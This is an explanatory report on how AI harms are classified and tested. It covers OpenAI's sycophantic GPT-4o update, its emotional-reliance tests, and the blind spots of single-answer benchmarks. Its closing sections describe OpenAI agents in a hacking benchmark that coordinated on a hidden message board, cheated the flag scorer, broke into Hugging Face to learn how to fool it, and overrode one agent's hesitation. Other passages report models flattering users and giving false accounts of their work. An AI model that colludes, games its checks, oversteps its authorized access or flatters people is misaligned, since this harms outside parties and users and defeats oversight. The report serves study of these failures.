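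The ruling has limits as evidence about AI. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The tribunal also asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, which doesn't require every answer to be right. A company that tested its chatbot and promptly fixed the problems it found would have a better defence than Air Canada, which gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A company that had measured a 3% error rate and done nothing might be in a worse position, since it could hardly claim ignorance.

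### Medical answers as a matter of quality

Wrong medical information can do far more damage than paying too much for a flight. In January 2026 Google removed some of its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, after a *Guardian* investigation. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*, the removed summaries answered two questions about the normal range for liver tests. The newspaper had found that they gave many numbers with little context and didn't account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts feared that someone with liver disease might compare a result with these numbers, decide it was normal, and put off further care.

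A Google spokesperson answered in terms of quality, telling Gizmodo that the company invests significantly in "the quality of AI Overviews" and that the vast majority provide accurate information. Google's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate and that high-quality websites supported it. Search Engine Journal reports that Google also called many of the examples incomplete screenshots and said that, as far as it could tell, the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice.

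Google could be right about many of the individual facts even if the critics are right about the danger. A range that is normal for one group of patients may be misleading for another, and a groundedness test would pass the summary if the cited website gave the same range. The summary lacked a warning that the range depends on the patient. Microsoft's completeness test is meant to catch such omissions, but it needs a reference answer for comparison, and only someone with medical training could write a good one.

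"The vast majority" is also a weak assurance for a service of this size. If people asked a search engine a million health questions a day and 99% of the summaries were accurate, 10,000 a day would still be inaccurate. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis that found no support in the cited sources for one in nine claims. An unsupported claim can still be true, and most false claims harm nobody, so we can't calculate from this figure how many people were harmed.

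Outsiders describe the same errors as harms. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, says the summaries put users directly at risk. Software generated that description, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view. In November 2026, Liver UK (2026) joined Cancer Research UK, Macmillan and other charities in asking the British government for safety standards for AI-generated health information. The charities also want someone to monitor its effects on patient safety and health inequalities, effects that no accuracy score would measure.

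Gizmodo describes what patients might do, but a lawsuit against OpenAI alleges an injury that has already happened. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reported in July 2026 that Scott Winters, a former pastor, says ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. No court had tested these allegations when Winters filed the suit. OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals. An answer that included a warning to that effect would pass MLCommons' test for specialized advice, even if the advice was unsound.

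Courts and researchers do not have to follow a company's own categories. Bonk (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for false answers in AI Overviews. Diaz (2026), in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, describes a study in *Nature* that found safety gaps in 17% of the summaries from a Google health agent. People in medicine ordinarily call misleading information a safety problem.

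### Should wrong answers count as safety problems?

The two usually have different causes, which is a good argument for keeping them apart. The bank's chatbot quotes the wrong fee because the schedule is out of date or the model misreads a table, but it explains money laundering because somebody has worked to get past its safeguards. The bank can fix the first problem with a corrected schedule and the second with better training or a filter, and few people are good at both jobs. One bad line in the schedule could even produce all 300 wrong answers, and a clerk could correct that line in a minute.

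Treating every error as a safety failure could also make the chatbot worse. If the bank refused to release any version that ever misquoted a fee, it would have to reject a new version that was wrong 2% of the time and keep the old one, which is wrong 3% of the time. The team might instead train the chatbot to decline all questions about fees, which would eliminate the wrong answers but leave customers to find the fees somewhere else.

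The security team also has limited attention. If 300 wrong fees a day went into the same queue as two prohibited answers every five days, the team would see 750 fee reports for each prohibited answer and would probably start skimming. If "safety" covered everything from a misspelt branch name to a nerve agent, nobody could use the label to decide what to read first.

All of this supports separate teams and queues, but it gives much less support to separate standards for equally severe harms. A customer loses the same $2,000 whether the cause was an attacker or an old spreadsheet. The causes are also not always distinct, because an attacker could plant a false fee on a web page that the chatbot reads, and the customer would see the same wrong answer that the old spreadsheet would have produced.

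The same type of error can also be trivial in one product and deadly in another. A hallucinated number may be the wrong year for a film or the wrong dose of a drug. Microsoft, AWS and Google sell general-purpose tests and can't know how serious an error will be in each customer's product, so customers can learn little about severity from the default categories. A hospital that copied the bank's settings would probably be making a serious mistake.

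Another objection is that an error filed under quality may never become visible outside the company. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform, users have no way to report the harm, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. Calling these errors safety failures would not by itself create a way to report them, but a company makes the problem worse if it publishes its safety results and keeps its quality results private.

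### Sorting a harm or lowering its scrutiny

A company can file a harm under quality for good reasons or to reduce obstacles to a launch, and the label is the same either way. In the Air Canada and Google cases, the companies treated wrong answers as defects to correct, but neither case shows that anyone moved a harm out of safety to avoid a stricter rule. Google withdrew the two liver summaries within days of the *Guardian*'s report, which shows it could act quickly once the press was involved. It is harder to know how Google would have treated the same complaint from a single patient.

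To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the company's records from before and after the decision. If the bank moved wrong fees from the safety report to the quality dashboard but kept the same pass mark, the same reviewers and the same power to delay a release, it has only changed where it reports them. If it dropped the pass mark when it moved them, it has lowered its scrutiny, whatever reason it gave. A move the bank planned months ahead is also less suspicious than one it made the week after a failed test.

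OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025. Even if the company acted in good faith, this lowered its scrutiny of persuasion in the sense that a high score could no longer stop a release. A harm can also lose its pass mark while staying in the same category, as dishonesty did at xAI in 2026.

Many harms are never reclassified because someone filed them under quality on the first day. An investigator could check whether the company estimated severity before it chose a category, and whether it treats equally costly failures alike. The bank could take every failure that cost someone more than $1,000, from both its safety and quality lists, and compare how long each took to fix, how senior the people told about it were, and whether it delayed a release. It might find that wrong answers about fixed-term deposits waited three weeks for a repair, while a rude poem held up a launch.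 That would be strong evidence that the attention each problem got depended on its label rather than its harm.

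## How did sycophancy and emotional dependence become safety issues at OpenAI?

Sycophancy can't be checked against a reference document, as a chatbot's answers about bank fees can, and until the spring of 2025 OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technologists at US government agencies, gives more worrying examples, such as an answer that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

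OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In a longer account on 2 May, it wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It said this could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI had not treated such behaviour as a safety matter when it decided to launch the update.

### Four kinds of review

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. It reviewed each candidate in four ways:

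- Offline evaluations: OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts to assess its usefulness and personality.
- Spot checks: experienced staff spent time talking to the model to judge whether it seemed helpful and respectful. They called these "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations: these were the launch-blocking tests, which dealt mostly with malicious users. The most capable models also went through red teaming and the tests for severe risks.
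- A/B tests: a small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

A flattering chatbot would easily pass most of the safety evaluations. Nobody involved is malicious, and the user asks a sincere question and leaves happy with a pleasant answer. OpenAI was also developing tests for deception, but it treated them, like its hallucination tests, mostly as a way to track progress.

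### How the training rewarded flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affects the model's personality.

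The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also like to hear that they are right. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often favoured a persuasive answer that confirmed a misconception over an accurate one. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

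The arithmetic can be shown with invented numbers, since OpenAI has not published its weights. Suppose a bank trains its chatbot on two signals and gives customer ratings a weight of w:

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × customer rating

A customer with large debts asks whether she is likely to get a mortgage. An honest "probably not" has a primary score of 0.8 and a customer rating of 0.5. A cheerful "you look like a strong candidate" has a primary score of 0.6 and a rating of 0.9.

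| Weight on customer ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If the weight starts at 0.2 and two teams each propose a change that adds 0.1, the honest answer still scores higher after either change alone. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, even though each team tested its own change and found nothing wrong.

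Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, among others. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially thought each may have contributed to the problem. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, gives a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

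### The decision to launch

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

In spot checks, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the numbers, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users. It later said this was the wrong decision.

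Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe a clearer objection. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found the version off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI overruled people who had correctly identified the problem, which is worse than failing to interpret vague unease.

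The A/B test was also a poor check for sycophancy, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by the same measure. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would likely do well. The expert testers were the only reviewers whose judgement did not depend on whether ordinary users enjoyed the answers or on a test written in advance.

The Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, and OpenAI had research projects on emotional reliance and on mirroring, but it had not made them part of the release process. Ways to measure sycophancy also existed. Anthropic had developed an evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to public test sets. Those tests might not have caught the April problem, though, because much of the research that Georgetown Law describes checks whether a model will agree with a false statement or echo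 a political opinion. A model could pass such tests and still praise every business plan that users show it.

### A rollback to another sycophantic version

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, so the company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

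OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering and annoying. OpenAI did not want to return to a still older version because that would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

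OpenAI may have made a reasonable trade, since the March version was evidently less extreme and hundreds of millions of people used those other abilities. But the rollback removed only the most obvious case, and OpenAI still accepted some sycophancy in exchange for better scores on things it could measure well.

### The promise to block launches

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. Where these problems "aren't perfectly quantifiable", it would rely on proxy measurements or qualitative signals. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to spot checks, let some users try new models early, and explain known limitations with each update.

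In principle this was a large change, because a tester's dislike of a model's personality could now be enough to stop a release, whereas before the tester had to argue against favourable numbers. But OpenAI did not specify how serious a concern had to be or who could block a release. In July 2025 Georgetown Law was still asking who had approved the April update, what score a model needed for release, and what testing had confirmed that the fixes worked. It noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries and had not arranged for independent verification of them.

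OpenAI also acknowledged that many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It said this use had not been a primary focus but would become a larger part of its safety work.

### Counting people in distress

Employees had worried about emotional dependence long before the April update. In 2020 OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and some users said they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

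But in early 2025 OpenAI did not know how often ChatGPT had disturbing conversations with its users. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are not enough to estimate how common such crises were.

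OpenAI's first estimates, published on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), give the share of weekly users who showed each of three kinds of warning sign. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report 800 million weekly users, so even small shares represent many people.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
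| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 1.2 million |

One person can show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added. OpenAI also warns that small differences in method can change the results considerably when the events are so rare. As with the bank's jailbreak grader, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 0.16% of all users, more than double the true share.

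Mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Both figures could be right, since the studies' figure covers people who might be vulnerable and OpenAI's covers those who showed signs in one week. Neither figure shows how many people ChatGPT made worse. Some of the people in the table would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have got useful help.

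### Emotional reliance becomes a safety test

With help from mental health clinicians, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers in such conversations. It defined concerning emotional reliance by signs such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. It then used the guides to train the model and to measure it.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the version of GPT-5 from 15 August with an update released on 3 October. The share of answers that broke no policy rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance, and from 27.3% to 92.6% on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The test cases were again deliberately hard, so the low starting scores don't reflect performance in ordinary use.

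The improvement looks smaller when clinicians grade the answers. On the automated tests, failures fell by about 95% for emotional reliance and 90% for mental health. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found 42% and 39% fewer undesirable answers. One would expect a bigger gain over GPT-4o, because OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies at launch. The clinicians saw different conversations, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI had also trained the model with the same guides it used to evaluate it, which may have improved the automated grades more than the clinicians' grades.

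The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so this agreement is real but modest. It limits how much anyone should read into a score of 97.6%.

OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. It confirmed in the GPT-5.1 system card that both were part of its safety review before release. About six months after the April update, OpenAI had a definition of emotional dependence, a set of tests for it and an entry on it in the safety report.

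The company also added safeguards around the model that don't depend on it detecting distress correctly in every answer. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

### Lawsuits over users' deaths

While OpenAI was developing these tests, families were suing it. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued in August 2025 over his death by suicide that April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions, and eventually gave him practical instructions. He began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, weeks before the sycophantic update, so that update can't have started the problem. After the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its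 safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, and more followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Cole's *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 40-year-old man who had allegedly become emotionally reliant on the chatbot. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated lawsuits on 1 December.

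That family's case concerns Mathias Habib, who was 15. His father told the broadcaster KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. By his count, reported in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek idea of a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organization that represents plaintiffs in several of the cases, accuses OpenAI of negligence. These are allegations, and the San Francisco court has not yet decided whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. If the father's description is accurate, the harm came partly through philosophical conversation, which a test for obvious signs of crisis might well miss.

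Eight state attorneys general made a different argument when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. Their main claim is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. OpenAI attributes the April update to badly weighted feedback. If the cases go to trial, internal records of why the company chose that version could matter a great deal.

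### Which of the four concerns have tests?

By September 2026, OpenAI had published tests for two of the four concerns it named in its promise, and tests that partly cover the other two. The table shows the closest test for each concern from the GPT-6 Astra system card, where OpenAI compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Concern | Closest published test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Conversations in which users had reported a factual error | Astra made substantially fewer errors |
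| Deception | False reports about coding work, and failing to admit that a search tool was unavailable | Sol's failure rates were 4 and 10 times Astra's |
| Reliability | Unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, in simulated office work | 3.4% for Astra, 18.8% for Sol |
| Personality | Simulated conversations about emotional reliance | Astra improved |

The hallucination test is well designed for its purpose. OpenAI checks both whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. The deception tests are also concrete, because testers can check whether a model ran the code it claims to have run.

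The match is looser for reliability, which OpenAI never defined in its promise. An assistant could avoid every unauthorized purchase and still give different answers to the same question on different days. Emotional reliance is also only one of several possible consequences of a model's personality, and a model can discourage dependence while still flattering people.

Sycophancy has become harder to track in OpenAI's publications. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among the model's significant advances. But the seven main points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra don't include sycophancy, personality or hallucinations. The Astra card's appendix on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reports results for mental health, emotional reliance, hallucination and deception, but not for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally,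 as it promised to, but outsiders can't tell from the appendix whether either model was more flattering than its predecessor.

### Has OpenAI stopped a launch on these grounds?

No public record shows that OpenAI has held back a model because testers disliked its personality. In 2026 it did pause some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI used the pause to improve its security, monitoring and alignment training, and held back some larger training runs for longer. It also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. These are serious restrictions, but they followed a security incident and did not concern how the model talks to people.

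The lack of a known case is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Engineers make many candidate versions of each update and discard most of them. If the company had listened to the Model Behavior team in April 2025 and rejected that version, the public would probably never have heard of it.

OpenAI's October 2025 update did much better on mental health but slightly worse on a test of factual questions, where its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI released it anyway, which seems sensible given the size of the other improvements. The decision shows that a decline on a "blocking concern" does not always block a release, and OpenAI has not published how large a decline would.

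The pressure to keep users continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he said the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company looks at whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but the flattering update had also made people return more often, so OpenAI can't tell from a rise in daily users alone whether people find the chatbot useful or have come to depend on it.

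OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, notes that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and that OpenAI had originally planned to retire it in August 2025. But a company that lets people become attached to a product may hurt them by taking it away. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, some users felt they had lost a friend.

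### What the new tests leave out

OpenAI's first tests for emotional reliance graded only the model's final answer in a prepared conversation. OpenAI tested Astra with simulated users who react to what the model writes, and graded every answer. This is closer to real use and addresses a weakness outsiders had noticed. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist, directs a Stanford laboratory that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. She praised GPT-5's specific advice but found that it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. That month, OpenAI said its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide.

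But people usually become dependent on a chatbot over many conversations. An hour-long test with a simulated user can't show whether a real person would stop calling friends or lose sleep. For self-harm and violence, OpenAI also tested Astra with a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI reports no such test for emotional reliance, where the pattern over several weeks may matter most.

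The tests also grade the chatbot's answers, so they don't measure harm to the user's life. OpenAI has studied users directly at least once, with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They analysed a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. A humanlike voice did not make people more attached. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more. It does suggest that developers could monitor how much people use a chatbot, which scores for individual answers would not reveal.

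OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1, one of its newer voice models, with deliberately difficult prompts in eight categories. The model's two lowest scores were 0.84 for mental health, up from 0.57 for the older voice mode, and 0.91 for emotional reliance, up from 0.72. It scored at least 0.97 in each of the other six.

Ordinary flattery can harm people who show no signs of psychosis, self-harm or unhealthy attachment. Someone might put their savings into a soggy cereal cafe because ChatGPT praised the idea, and that answer would probably pass all the tests for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance.

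## Which harms do tests of single answers miss?

Whether ChatGPT's praise for the soggy cereal cafe hurts anyone depends on who asked and how often ChatGPT had encouraged them before. Most safety benchmarks leave out this kind of context. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and recorded by hand which risks each one covers, how it measures them, and how it connects the results to the real world. The table gives their main counts, which they regard as a guide to trends rather than exact figures.

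| Feature of the benchmark | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only known risks that the designers defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass rates | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer | 143 | 68% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Looks for unforeseen risks | 2 | 1% |

Tests of single answers can miss harms that build up over time, appear only across many users, depend on what somebody wants the answer for, arise between AI systems, or take a form that nobody thought to test. These tests are still useful because they are cheap to run and the same for every model, and they work well when the whole danger is in the text, as with instructions for making a nerve agent.

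### Harms that build up slowly or across many users

Suppose the bank's junior advisers ask the chatbot to explain every mortgage rule instead of learning the rules themselves. All its answers are correct, so a grader would pass every one, but after two years few of the advisers can spot a wrong answer. To find this out, the bank would have to test the advisers, and ideally compare them with colleagues who had worked without the chatbot. Emotional dependence is another slow harm, and a better-documented one. OpenAI and its academic partners studied it by following people for a month.

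Longer test conversations can catch some gradual problems. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health. In some of its conversations, the teenager reveals a problem gradually, and in others the teenager hints at it or presents it as fiction. A model that would pass if the teenager stated the problem bluntly may fail in these conversations.

Other harms are too small to see in any one conversation. Suppose employers ask a chatbot whether to interview a man or an equally qualified woman, and it picks the man 51% of the time. No single answer is wrong, since either candidate is a fair choice. A test with 1,000 such questions has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so testers couldn't tell 51% from an even split. They would need nearly 10,000 questions to reduce the margin to 1 point. Over a million decisions, men would get 20,000 more interviews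 than women.

A chatbot could also make opinions more uniform without giving anyone a bad answer. If a million pupils ask what a novel means and all get the same sensible reading, every answer passes the test, but the pupils' essays will probably be more alike. A grader would have to compare the essays with each other to notice.

The number of users also matters for ordinary failures. On scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the study's standard in 12.5% of cases. But many more teenagers use ChatGPT, and the researchers estimated about 46,000 such conversations a month for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5. After allowing for severity and the quality of the answers, they put the potential harm about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are rough estimates of exposure and don't show how many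 teenagers came to harm. Still, the pass rates alone would make the two products seem to pose the same problem.

### Harmless answers in a harmful plan

People with bad intentions can get help from a model without sending the plainly harmful requests that refusal tests use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes hackers whose openly malicious requests the company's models consistently refused. Most of the hackers' observed requests were otherwise innocuous, and they probably used the answers elsewhere. The 2026 edition adds that such people may use different companies' models for different parts of one operation. Each developer would then see only part of the plan and could truthfully report an excellent refusal rate.

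The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general argument from cases like these. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Whether an answer does harm often depends on how somebody uses it. A phishing email, which tricks people into opening a malicious link, may be word for word an ordinary email about a deadline. Only the page behind the link is malicious.
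2. The model usually can't see that context, and a person with bad intentions can withhold it.
3. Without the context, the model can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, it would have to stop writing emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers can't prevent misuse by changing the model alone, and that the main defences belong where attackers use what the model produces. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Disinformation is similar. They cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. A model that never wrote a falsehood could still supply accurate summaries for someone else to put in a misleading context.

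Despite its broad title, the argument is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection. They accept that studying models makes sense when the concern is people relying on wrong legal or medical advice. Even for misuse they allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed sexual images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who consented. Many developers solve this by refusing to generate any nudity. So in practice, whether a developer can deal with a harm inside the model depends partly on how much people would lose from a blanket refusal, which for most people is little with AI-generated nudes but a lot with emails.

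The forum post *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree with much of this, because they say red teaming and safety training are still useful.

The disagreement matters more for dangerous capabilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's code of practice separates a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its setting makes possible). If a model can find unknown flaws in software, it has that ability wherever somebody runs it, so a developer can sensibly test for it even if the test can't show how much harm will follow. Narayanan and Kapoor also want red teams to give early warning of what attackers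 could do with the best models.

Their example from biology is less convincing now. They argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was already online and that the hard part for a terrorist was the practical work, such as keeping cells alive in a laboratory. That is a good argument against worrying about a model that only repeats what is on the internet, but it is weaker when a model can work out why an experiment failed, which is one reason OpenAI now tests for that kind of help. Models also have more context than they did in 2024, since they may remember earlier conversations or work among a company's files, but someone can still hide a plan by splitting it between several accounts.

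### When AI agents found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other.

Two investigators from METR and one from the safety organization Redwood Research later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and around 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

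The test contributed to the problem. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken through the intended flaw, so many agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. They looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face's systems did not help their scores.

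A test of single answers would have been unlikely to reveal this. The earliest note OpenAI found, from a training run in May, was one agent's request for a missing file. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes an agent that recognised it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on as if someone had authorized it. If OpenAI had tested that agent alone, it might have recorded only the sensible hesitation. Some agents refused to take part, but 533 had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of those quickly joined.

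Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and that a few assigned work to the rest. Together, the agents reached milestones that the investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Testing one agent's hacking skill would therefore have underestimated what the group could do.

The incident supports both sides of the argument about model properties. The agents found previously unknown flaws in other people's software, an ability they would have in any setting. But the same model can be far more dangerous in one setting than in another. OpenAI had run the agents without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. In a test it built afterwards, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system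 prompt.

Better monitoring might also have stopped the attack. OpenAI was not running its programs for reading models' reasoning on these evaluations, and it believes they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Employees had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance.

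Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts. Those agents made mistakes, and the investigators probably did not catch them all. The investigators also did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The main facts are fairly secure, since OpenAI's own account agrees with them, but the motives of the agents under investigation are harder to establish.

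### Harms that nobody foresaw

People had foreseen the general kind of harm behind the break-in, though not the form it took. The EU's code already listed collusion between AI systems as something to assess. But OpenAI had no test for whether its agents would attack an outside company during an evaluation, and such a test would have been hard to write because the agents were worried about a check that did not exist.

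Yu and colleagues sort benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and how well they understand it. 170 benchmarks test familiar risks in predetermined ways, while 33 search for new forms of risks that people already expect, for instance by automatically rewriting jailbreaks until one works. Five test for problems that machine-learning researchers know well but safety testers usually ignore, such as worse performance on data unlike the training data. Only two look for risks that nobody has described.

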